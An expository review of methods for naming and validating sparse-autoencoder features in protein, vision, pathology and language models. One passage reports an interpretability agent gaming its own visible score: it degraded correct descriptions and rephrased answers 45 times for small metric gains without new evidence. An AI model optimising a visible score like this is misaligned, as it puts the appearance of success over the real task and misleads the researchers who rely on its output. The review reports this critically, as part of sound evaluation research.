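In May 2026, Biohub released ESMC with descriptions of all 16,384 features in its main dictionary. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* attributes the descriptions to an "agentic pipeline" that maps features onto known biology from protein databases. An agent here is a language model that can carry out several steps, look at the results and decide what to do next.

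Yoo's slides, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, named after the preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues (2026), outline how agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 describe a feature. The agents start with the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate the feature most strongly, along with those proteins' functional annotations and secondary structure, meaning which parts of the chain form helices or strands. They then repeatedly propose, check and revise a hypothesis. They use several splits of the data and hold some proteins back, so that a description has to fit proteins other than the ones it was based on.

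This is a better design than a single prompt, but users can't easily tell how well it worked. Yoo's slides give no accuracy figures for the descriptions, and the public dataset doesn't include individual scores for them. For most features, the dataset gives a threshold above which the description should be reliable. It also comes with a warning that descriptions may miss nuances when a feature has a complex meaning or is rarely active in Swiss-Prot.

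In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count the features in each of the dataset's categories, the largest of which are structural motifs (3,096), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254). Every feature has a description, whereas Lu and colleagues found Swiss-Prot labels for only 21.3% of the features in their own ESMC dictionary. This higher coverage doesn't show that the agents' descriptions are correct, because an explainer nearly always writes something, even when a database search would find no match.

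Two entries, or cards, from the dataset show how much descriptions can differ in quality. The percentages are shares of 208 million proteins.

| | Feature 7 | Feature 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Description (shortened) | One exposed position in the seven-part repeat of long coiled coils | Collagen repeats, but also membrane helices and stretches rich in proline or glycine |
| Activation pattern | A sharp peak every seven amino acids | Broad activation over whole segments |
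| Example proteins | Golgin-84, Cep290 | Collagens, light-harvesting proteins |
| Proteins in which it is active | 9.5 million (4.6%) | 50.7 million (24%) |
| Highest activation | 20.4 | 8.4 |

A coiled coil consists of helices wound around each other, and its sequence follows a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids. The card for feature 7 predicts that, in a new coiled coil, the feature will peak at every seventh amino acid, on the side that faces the water, and have little activity elsewhere. Peaks at every third or fourth amino acid would prove the prediction wrong. *Weird features in protein LLMs* provides some separate evidence for it. The paper examines the internal activity of ESM-C directly, in a protein that is mostly long helices, and finds that every seventh amino acid has a distinct representation, so the spacing is not an artifact of the agents or the dictionary.

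Someone who finds feature 7 active in an uncharacterised protein has good reason to look for a coiled coil and knows how it is aligned. Feature 9 is much less helpful. It is active in a quarter of all proteins, and it doesn't tell the user whether to expect collagen, a structural protein found mostly outside cells, or a membrane helix, which sits in the oily layer around a cell or one of its compartments.

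Feature 9 might still have one meaning that the agents missed. Each feature's card lists the ten features with the most similar directions. Features 7 and 9 are on each other's lists, and four more features appear on both. In collagen, where every third amino acid is glycine, feature 9 peaks on the two positions between the glycines. It may belong to a group of features that track position within a repeating pattern. If so, the agents have listed places where such patterns occur without naming the pattern. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test with artificial repeats of different lengths.

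Or the dictionary may be too small. Biohub notes that a small dictionary may use one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers and calcium-binding loops. Biohub has also trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on the same layer. If collagen and membrane helices activate different features in a larger dictionary, the "but also" in the description is accurate, because the original feature mixes the two. The agents have described only the dictionary with 16,384 features, so a user would have to compare the features by their activations.

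### How descriptions go wrong

Feature 14's description is less specific than feature 9's, which at least excludes many proteins. Its card describes "terminus-proximal functional modules", which can be either the core of a folded domain or a short binding motif in a disordered stretch, often near one end of the protein. Almost every protein has one or the other, but the feature is active in only 3.7% of proteins, so the description leaves out whatever sets those proteins apart. Anyone can check a card this way by estimating how many proteins the description fits and comparing that with how many activate the feature.

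The descriptions of features 7 and 14 are equally fluent, so fluency doesn't show whether a feature's examples have anything in common. An explainer with thousands of biological terms to choose from can always find one broad enough to cover 20 unrelated proteins. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of work on text models, treats a description as a hypothesis and lists ways to test it, including "descriptive collision", which checks whether the same explanation also fits unrelated features. Feature 14's description would probably fit hundreds of unrelated features.

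It also helps to check whether the examples are consistent before trusting the description. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* describes a pipeline that combines language-model descriptions with matches to more than 20 annotation sources and an alignment of the structures around the regions where a feature is active. If those regions share neither a shape nor an annotation, a confidently worded description of them is suspect.

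Common tests reward long lists joined by "or". Suppose a feature is active in 100 out of 10,000 proteins, 60 of those 100 are collagens, and the set contains no other collagens. The description "collagen" then has perfect precision and a recall of 0.6. Adding "or a membrane helix" covers another 30 active proteins but also 2,500 inactive ones, so precision falls to 90/2,590, or about 0.03. Yet on a test of ten active and ten inactive proteins picked at random, "collagen" gets 16 of the 20 right on average, and the longer description gets about 16.5. The worse description scores higher because half the proteins in the test are active, compared with 1% of the full set.

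Explainers can also just repeat the metadata. If all the examples are labelled as kinases, an explainer may answer "kinases" even if the feature marks one small loop. Setlur and colleagues make the related criticism that descriptions from language models depend on the existing literature about the proteins and may not make full use of their structure. A reader can guard against this by looking for a statement about position. Feature 7's card has one, and it would be informative even without the names of the example proteins.

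Relying on the literature also biases descriptions towards proteins that people have studied. The ESMC agents worked from Swiss-Prot, but the features are active across a far larger and mostly uncharacterised set of proteins. The cards show how serious this is for a given feature. Feature 12's highest activation among the 208 million proteins is 24.2. In the well-annotated subset of Swiss-Prot that the card uses, only three proteins reach half of that, and the fourth strongest reaches 8.5. The description, about disordered ends of proteins involved in immune and microbial defence, may be right for those three and wrong for most of the proteins that activate the feature strongly. For feature 7, the four strongest annotated proteins all exceed 16 out of a maximum of 20.4, so its description has much firmer support.

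Mistakes like these can pass unnoticed into later work. Hu and colleagues used each protein's 64 most active ESMC features to predict what kind of reaction an enzyme catalyses. They were right for 78.9% of test proteins, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences. They then used the descriptions to explain the predictions. For example, the most informative feature for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, has a description about the geometry of their catalytic site, which is some evidence that this one description is right. But the classifier used only the feature numbers, so shuffling all 16,384 descriptions would not have changed its accuracy.

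### Whether agents beat a single prompt

The most detailed comparison used a text model. Parkhamchuk and Payne started with Delphi, a widely used tool that shows a language model some examples and prompts it once for a description. They read its descriptions of 50 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described a feature's inputs when its effect on the model's next word would have explained it better. Two were factually wrong and three were hard to read.

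They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, and pairs that differed only in the supposed cause. It could also try to disprove its own hypothesis, or change the feature inside the model and watch the output. On 27 features, the agent's descriptions scored 81.6% on average and Delphi's scored 83.8%. Each method had the best score on 13 features.

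Human experts scored only 67.6%, which makes the scoring look doubtful. For one feature, an expert wrote that it was active on "so far" and "thus far", and on the "to" in "to date". A language model using this description to judge which sentences would activate the feature scored 59%. With Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", it scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in the expert's description confused the grading model. If so, the test penalised the kind of careful description that the agent was supposed to produce.

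The agent fitted its descriptions to the test. In several runs it found a correct description, kept refining it and finished with a worse one. In another it rephrased its answer 45 times for a gain of about 2% without gathering any new evidence. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. The final test of a protein agent should therefore be separate from the score the agent can see while it works.

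*From Input to Output* (2026) reports a better result for agents, also on Gemma features. Its agent, DAFI, investigates both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output, and it outperformed baselines designed for one or the other. This fits Parkhamchuk and Payne's finding that Delphi missed features that are mainly about the output. An agent may help most when a standard gallery provides the wrong kind of evidence, and less when a good gallery already shows what the feature represents.

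That would be a reason to expect more from agents in biology, where the standard evidence is often inadequate. An agent could look up a structure, mutate one amino acid and run the protein model again, or build an artificial coiled coil and see whether the peaks move with the repeat. *Automatic Labelling of PLMs For Generation* (2025) uses a much simpler form of trial and error to label individual neurons in protein models with biophysical properties. An explainer model writes several hypotheses for each neuron, a second model predicts activations from each hypothesis, and the hypothesis whose predictions correlate best with the actual activations becomes the label.

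We can't tell from the protein results so far whether the extra steps are worth it. Simon and Zou's single prompts and Biohub's agents used different protein models, dictionaries, explainers and metadata, so comparing their descriptions would mean little even if both sets had scores. A fair test would give both kinds of explainer the same features and metadata, then ask for predictions at each amino acid on proteins from unfamiliar families. The cost would be manageable. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,400 to $28,000 for a dictionary the size of ESMC's.

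When only a few features matter, experts can still write the descriptions themselves. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. It finds familiar causes, such as bonds between cysteines, and some candidate amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. It identifies them largely by hand and mentions automatic annotation by language models only as future work.

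## Naming visual features with models that link images and words

Visual features are easier to name than protein features because people can see what is in the exemplars, but they don't always have a word for what the exemplars have in common. A feature might respond to a texture, to light from one side, or to whatever is in one corner of the picture. Gu and colleagues show two features that are active on nearly the same patches of the same images, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. They also found an "elsewhere" feature in DINOv3. Features of this type are active on the area around an object, but only when the object is there, so a caption of the strongest patches would describe the background.

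Most current methods get their words from models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. Before these models existed, researchers needed people to label the pictures in detail.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named single units of image classifiers by checking which labelled objects they lit up on. Their dataset, Broden, marks about 1,200 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its activations across the dataset, stretched the resulting map to the size of the image, and measured its overlap with each concept, called intersection over union:

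IoU = pixels in both the active area and the concept / pixels in at least one of them

A unit counted as a detector if its highest IoU with any concept was above 0.04, and it was named after that concept. This threshold is lenient, since an IoU of 0.04 equals an F1 of about 0.08, whereas Simon and Zou required an F1 of 0.5 for proteins. The threshold is low partly because the 0.5% rule keeps the active area small. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the unit's active 0.5% falls entirely inside it, the precision is perfect but the IoU is only 0.1.

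The labels worked better for objects than for simple patterns. In the last of five layers, human raters judged 71% of the labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, where units respond to colours and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues say this is because Broden has too few words for such patterns. In a middle layer, the method chose "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had called "horizontal lines". Both labels may fit the images that activate the unit most strongly, but only "horizontal lines" would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to window blinds.

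### The nearest word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the labelled pixels with CLIP. One half of CLIP turns images into vectors and the other half does the same for text, and training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption together. The method has three steps:

1. Run a set of unlabelled images and a list of words through CLIP, and record how similar each image is to each word.
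2. Run the same images through the network under study, and record the unit's average activation on each one.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best follow the activations.

The third step needs a definition of "best follow". Cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The most accurate rule scores each word by how well it fits the images that strongly activate the unit, and subtracts a penalty for words that fit most images.

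A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Feature 1 responds to stripes. Feature 2 responds to any object in the lower left corner, so its top images have nothing else in common. Each score is a word's average similarity to the feature's top images minus that word's average similarity to all images.

| Word | All images | Feature 1, top images | Feature 1, score | Feature 2, top images | Feature 2, score |
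|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| striped | 0.18 | 0.27 | **0.09** | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| zebra | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| fence | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 | **0.01** |

Without the subtraction, both features would be named "animal", because that word is fairly close to everything. With it, feature 1 is correctly named "striped". If "striped" were missing from the list, the name would be "zebra", even if half the top images showed shirts and awnings. Feature 2 is named "fence" because its top images happen to include a few extra fences. The method picks the word with the highest score, however low that score is, so every feature gets a name.

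As with protein databases, a longer list of words makes a lucky match more likely. Suppose a meaningless feature's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the words were independent, the best of 20,000 would typically score about 0.04, which could look like a real match. One precaution is to draw many random sets of images, find the best word for each set, and name a feature only if its best word scores higher than those of 95% of the random sets.

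Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *CAPTOR*, link caption words to clusters of similar image patches and test those links against chance. They shuffle the captions 200 times and record the strongest link that each word gets by chance. "Handbag", which appears in only 34 of their 15,000 captions, has a raw score of 3.57, compared with 0.63 for "person". But shuffled captions often give "handbag" a score of up to 1.85 and "person" only 0.06. Relative to chance, the link for "person" is therefore more than five times as strong as the link for "handbag".

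Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on the units of a network's last layer, where the right name for each unit is the name of its class. For a network that classifies scenes, their method chose exactly the right name for 58% of the units they could test, and Network Dissection did so for 44%. They also tested a network that classifies ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object, and scored how close each label was in meaning to the true class name, where 1 is identical. The average was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with a list of the class names themselves. CLIP could therefore recognise the right name almost every time when it was on the list. For units inside a network, nobody knows which words should be on the list. The descriptions were a good match for about 65% of 500 randomly chosen units.

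Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) apply the nearest-word idea to sparse autoencoders in *Discover-then-Name*. They train the dictionary on CLIP's image vectors, so each feature's direction lies in the same space as the vectors for words. They then name each feature with the word whose vector points in the most similar direction, which requires no probe images. The method is quick, but it works only for models that also encode text. It also assumes that image features point towards words, but when other researchers trained autoencoders on CLIP's image and text vectors together, most features were active only for images or only for text.

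### Features that respond to words

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoid that problem by training a new CLIP whose own outputs are sparse features. They changed the usual training by setting negative outputs to zero and widening the output from 768 numbers to 55,296. In the sparser of their two large models, about 0.5% of the features are active on a typical input. The model classified images as accurately as a standard CLIP trained on the same data, but was somewhat worse at matching pictures to captions.

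Most of the model's features respond to both images and text, so a researcher can name a feature by running words through the model and seeing which ones activate that feature most. Qin and colleagues did this with 98,619 words. One feature responds to the word "dog" and to photographs, logos and written text about dogs. Another responds to British banknotes, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. A program that kept only the top word would name this feature after one city, so printing several words and some images is safer.

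Qin and colleagues report that the top words and images agree for most features, but they give examples rather than an accuracy figure. One of their experiments gives some further support. They connected the model to a language model that answers questions about pictures, switched off the features most activated by the word for the correct answer, and boosted those most activated by another word chosen at random. The answers moved away from the first word and towards the second, although strong boosts often produced garbled text. Features found through words therefore affect how the combined system describes pictures.

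The main drawback is that this approach can't name the features of an existing model. Someone who needs to understand DINOv3 or a hospital's scan classifier would have to train a replacement, and the replacement might learn different features.

### Captions and edited images

A single word is often not enough to describe a visual feature. For MILAN (2022), Hernandez and colleagues asked people to describe the image regions that most strongly activated thousands of units, then trained a model to write similar descriptions for other units. The model can produce phrases that aren't on any preset list. When Oikarinen and Weng compared the methods, they found some of MILAN's descriptions very accurate, but many too general or wrong. MILAN also depends on human descriptions, so people would probably have to write new ones before it could be used in a very different field.

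Chiaburu and colleagues use general-purpose models instead. LLaVA captions the image patches, and Gemma proposes a concept from the captions and the feature's activations. Gemma then uses that concept to predict activations on new images. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

A feature can be meaningful and still score low here, because the captions leave out a lot of visual detail and the resulting explanations mostly use generic words. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest giving the images directly to a newer model. This would remove one source of error, but a written description would still leave things out, as Gu and colleagues' gallery tests showed.

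Captions also can't separate properties that always occur together. Separating them takes an experiment. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding a unit's top images, generating new images, editing them and measuring the unit's activation. If a unit's top images all show men in bow ties, for example, MAIA can remove the bow tie, put it on a dog, or replace it with a necktie. If the activation drops when the bow tie is removed and stays low with the necktie, "bow tie" is a better description than "formal clothes". MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

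Gu and colleagues made the altered images in their galleries the other way round, by editing the feature instead of the picture. If h is the activity at one patch, z the feature's activation there and d its direction, the edited activity is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · d

The edit multiplies the feature's activation by γ, so setting γ to 0 removes the feature and setting it to 2 doubles it. The edit changes only the patches that hold most of the feature's activation, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Strengthening one feature of the image model SigLIP 2 added green herbs to several different scenes. Another feature, from a dictionary that describes whole images, made car headlights taller and brighter, which is a more precise label than most people would have written from a gallery of cars.

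The edited pictures aren't always reliable. When Gu and colleagues ran them back through the image model, the patch feature changed in the intended direction in only 64% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. For features of whole images, which they edit through combinations of patch features, the figure was 87%. In one of eight tests, adding edited pictures to a gallery of top examples lowered prediction accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Anyone naming features this way should measure the activation again after each edit and discard the pictures in which it didn't move as intended.

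### Checking names against annotated pictures

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how well features match what people have marked in photographs. They used the bird dataset CUB, which has 312 attributes such as "striped belly", and COCO, which has everyday scenes with labelled objects.

Several features can share one name, because a dictionary may split a concept into parts. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. Feature A is active on 50 of them and on no other photographs, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Feature B is active on the other 40 of the remaining 50 and on 10 photographs without a striped belly. If activity in either feature counts as a detection, the pair finds 90 of the 100 with 10 false alarms, and the F1 rises to 0.9. The program starts with the feature that fits best, removes the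 photographs that feature accounts for, and picks the feature that best fits the rest. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did.

This method can combine features only with "or", but the example Klotz and colleagues use to motivate it needs "and". In that example, one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies. "Stripes or belly" would include striped wings and plain bellies, not just striped bellies.

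A feature may also match a name because it responds to something that accompanies the concept. For example, a feature for wet streets could match "umbrella". To detect this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a spotted breast, or a street with and without the umbrella, and removed the failed edits. Their score adds the fraction of pairs in which the features for the added attribute switch on to the fraction in which those for the removed attribute switch off. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2.

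The two tests sometimes disagree. With one common type of autoencoder on the bird photographs, matches kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that correlates with an attribute without representing it. On the COCO scenes, how well an autoencoder's features matched the labels in groups barely predicted its score on edited pairs. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries, though their largest had only 4,096 features, and bigger datasets may need more.

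These tests are more informative than scores based on how similar a feature's top images are. One such score, for "monosemanticity", hardly changed when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with untrained ones or even with random activations. Chiaburu and colleagues found that it can also rank autoencoders in the opposite order from scores for their written explanations. On ImageNet pictures, one autoencoder had a monosemanticity of 0.08 and an average explanation score of 0.21, while another had 0.01 and 0.42. Qin and colleagues' claim that Sparse CLIP is more interpretable than ordinary autoencoders rests on a similar measure, so it needs support from annotated pictures or edits.

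### Names for tissue patterns

Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, using terms that rarely appear in ordinary captions. "Cribriform", for instance, describes glands full of round holes, like a sieve. Matching images to the nearest terms still works badly, even with versions of CLIP trained on captioned pathology images.

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, explained programs that classify slides rather than the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they faced the same problem of turning image vectors into words. They took 989 terms from the captions of educational pathology videos and scored how strongly each term was present in the slides. A language model then described what distinguishes each class of tumour. For 11 classes with well-known appearances, a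 second language model scored these descriptions against references that pathologists had curated. The second model's scores agreed closely with a pathologist's.

| How the terms were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity, all terms | 0.11 |
| Cosine similarity, 25 closest terms for each small image | 0.31 |
| Sparse combination of terms for each small image | 0.47 |
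| Sparse combination of terms for the whole slide | 0.50 |

Using all the cosine similarities was no better than chance because many pathology terms have similar vectors. An image of dead tissue might be close to "necrosis", "debris" and "ulceration", even without an ulcer. A sparse combination rebuilds the image's vector as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. Once "necrosis" has accounted for most of the vector, "ulceration" adds little and gets a weight of zero. A sparse autoencoder uses the same kind of sum, except that here the directions are the vectors of words from a list. The same calculation could be tried on a feature's direction if the feature comes from a model with a text half.

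The choice of model mattered almost as much as the method. The score was 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP, but 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, two other pathology models. Classifiers built on all three were accurate, so a model can evidently separate tumours well without matching them to the right words.

Extending the list to 3,346 terms made no significant difference, but adding the specific terms that were in the references but missing from the list raised the score by 5 points on average, and by 22 points for one liver cancer. The descriptions also included findings that don't belong in the organ. For throat and mouth tumours caused by a virus, the system correctly described dark, tightly packed cells and many immune cells, but called the pattern typical of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

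Radiology has similar difficulties. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a language model searches for scans by choosing features whose descriptions fit a request. When asked for a CT scan of an elderly patient's abdomen, it found the right kind of image using features from DINOv3. Using features from BiomedParse, a medical image model, it chose a mix of CT and MRI descriptions and retrieved chest images. Experts have not yet evaluated the descriptions.

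Many pathology models have no text half at all because they learned from slides alone. Yoshai and Shaked give such models words by counting. They sort image patches into clusters and, for each term, calculate

score = (cluster's average share of images whose captions use the term − its average share of other images) / standard deviation of its share

If a cluster usually fills 30% of an image when the caption mentions "necrosis" and 10% when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 10%, the score is 2. On breast cancer slides, this approach located types of tissue better than methods that used a trained pathology text model, even when the image model had never seen a caption. On lung slides, the two were about equal. The same score would work for a sparse autoencoder, using a feature's average activation instead of the cluster's share of the image. But captions describe whole images, so tissues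 that usually appear together could be given each other's names.

The most direct solution is to have pathologists mark the tissue. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used outlines that panels of three pathologists had drawn on prostate samples. They named 69 of 2,048 features after six patterns used in grading cancer. They also trained the autoencoder further on these outlines, so the features were partly shaped to fit the names. This method suits someone who wants a grading tool whose evidence they can see, but it can't reveal which patterns the original model had learned by itself.

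For cribriform glands, the combined activation of 24 features separated marked from unmarked tissue with a score of 0.90, where chance is 0.5. It still scored 0.85 on images from another hospital, slightly higher than a network trained directly on the same outlines. The features also affected the grading. When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the features for each of the three grades of tissue in turn, the program assigned that grade 98%, 49% and 90% less often. Removing random features of similar activity never made the program assign a grade more than 15% less often.

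The names are more reliable for groups of features than for single ones. All 16 features for well-formed glands responded most to well-formed glands, but only one of the five features for comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland) responded most to comedonecrosis. Most of these five features are also in the set for cords of tumour cells, because pathologists often mark both patterns in the same samples. "Highest-grade tumour tissue" would be a safer name for the other four.

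## Testing whether a name is right

The same tests apply whether a name came from a database, a measurement or a language model. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive. (Switching off one feature takes only about a second of computing, but someone has to decide for each feature which output ought to change.)

| Test | Main cost | What a pass shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
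| Prediction on new data | New examples for each feature | The name fits the places where the feature is active | Whether the model learned the pattern or uses it |
| Random-weight control | One more dictionary per layer | The match needs a trained model | Whether a rival name fits better |
| Retraining | Several more dictionaries | The feature isn't an accident of one training run | Whether the name is correct |
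| Intervention | Extra model runs for each feature | The model's output depends on the feature as the name implies | Whether the real system works that way |
| Comparison with experiments | Laboratory work, unless the data already exist | The features change as the real system does | Whether the match would hold in other conditions |

### Predicting new cases

In this test, a person or a language model sees only the name and marks where the feature should be active in new inputs. The marks are then compared with the real activations. The inputs must not have been used to choose the feature or the name. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) accordingly splits its 1,200 text sequences, using 60% to train the dictionary, 20% to select features and 20% to judge them.

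The choice of inactive cases largely determines how hard the test is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common design with 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. Suppose a judge gets 90% of each kind right, for a score of 0.9, but the feature is active on only 1% of ordinary texts. Out of 10,000 ordinary texts, the judge would mark 90 of the 100 active ones and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only one marked text in 12 would activate the feature.

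Including near misses makes the test harder. One way to find them is to split the name into parts and look for inputs that have all but one. Simon and Zou's feature 939 is active on one conserved amino acid in a short protein motif called the Nudix box. Near misses would be the same amino acid outside the box, the other positions inside it, and a Nudix box with that amino acid replaced. If the feature stays active after the replacement, it responds to the position rather than the amino acid. For a cyclone feature, the obvious near misses are strong winter storms outside the tropics.

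Apparent failures need checking before they count against a name. Feature 939 was also strongly active on a protein with no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein.

### Random-weight controls

A name can predict a feature's activations perfectly even if the model has learned nothing. Researchers therefore repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights to find out which names appear without learning.

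When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, no feature matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, but hundreds matched single amino acids. The lack of concept matches rules out the possibility that a name like "kinase domain" arises because a large dictionary matches any list of concepts by luck, or because the pattern is so plain in the sequence that any network would pass it on. Simon and Zou tried 20 dictionaries per layer for the trained model and only six for the shuffled one, but that small advantage can hardly explain a difference between 2,548 features and none. The control doesn't show that ESM-2 represents what kinases do, though, since a model that had only memorised common kinase sequences would also pass. And because features in the shuffled model matched single amino acids, "glycine" can be an accurate name for a feature without being evidence that the model learned anything.

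MacMillan and Ouellette also found daily and yearly cycles in an untrained GraphCast, so the names "daily" and "seasonal" are not evidence of learning either. More specific names, such as "rainforest in daylight", might still be evidence, but they compared only the top 20 features of each network, and only by eye. A firmer control for the cyclone name would be to score the untrained network's features against the same storm outlines.

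The control has to be scored the same way as the name, and some scoring methods are too easy to do well on. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to recognise where the features were active. In the larger models, it did about as well for random networks as for trained ones, so high scores did not require a trained network. It did no better than chance when each word fragment got a new random vector every time it appeared, so high scores did depend on consistent inputs.

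The two sets of features still differed. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few word fragments in every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular fragments. A description like "the word 'the'" can be right for a feature from either kind of network, so a high score shows only that someone can describe the feature. Simon and Zou's control was more informative because most Swiss-Prot concepts are more complex than a single input symbol.

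### When the dictionary itself is random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made part of the dictionary random instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values and trained the directions. In a third, called soft-frozen, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

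The partly random dictionaries did surprisingly well. Their summary scores were 0.87 for the accuracy of descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, and 0.73 for editing facts in the model by changing features, against 0.72. The explainer also produced fluent, high-scoring names for their features, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines.

However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which is enough to give it a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction worth learning. The stricter versions did worse. With fixed directions, the fact-editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features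 had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So the usual scores exaggerate how much training adds, but these results don't show that it adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

In their other experiment, they built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked which ones the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four autoencoder types recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, the type used for GraphCast and Geneformer, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If real models are similar, a feature named after a rare protein motif is more likely to be a mixture of features than one named after a common domain.

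Researchers who have replied so far have mostly accepted the result and looked for better measurements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats it as one reason to audit the benchmarks. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, shows that a comparison with a random dictionary can reverse when the effect is measured per unit of change in the model's activity. Switching off a trained dictionary's rarest features had about 0.7 times the effect of switching off equally rare features from a random one. But the trained features made smaller changes to the model's activity, and per unit of change their effect was about 1.7 times as large.

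### Training the dictionary again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large dictionaries on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 were shared across seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more across seeds than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

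A feature in one dictionary can lack a counterpart in another even when both dictionaries represent the same thing. Suppose a weather model represents the time of year as a position on a circle. One dictionary might cover the circle with four features that peak in the middle of each season, and another with four that peak where the seasons meet. Both could describe the whole year, but the "midwinter" feature in the first would have no counterpart in the second.

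A feature's stability across seeds also hints at its importance. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild a language model's activity and preserve its predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a practical way to check a feature:

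1. Train at least one more dictionary on the same data, with the same settings and a different seed.
2. Pair the features of the two dictionaries one to one, so that the paired directions are as similar as possible overall.
3. Run new inputs through both dictionaries and calculate the difference between what the paired features add to the model's activity.
4. If the feature's effect matters, switch off each of the pair in turn and compare the changes in the model's output.

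For the third step, the error is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all the inputs, and r is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. Li accepts a pair if the error is at most 0.25. With r = 1, c = 0.98 and ρ = 0.95, the error is 0.14 and the pair passes. If c falls to 0.95 and ρ to 0.90, the error is 0.29 and the pair fails, although the directions are still very close. Whatever r is, a pair can pass only if c × ρ is at least 0.87. In the seasons example, the nearest directions are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, so no pair could pass.

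Li tested pairs of matched features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by switching the features off. Switching off either feature in a pair had nearly the same effect for 12% of pairs in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. Checking the pairs at the layer itself was much faster and gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

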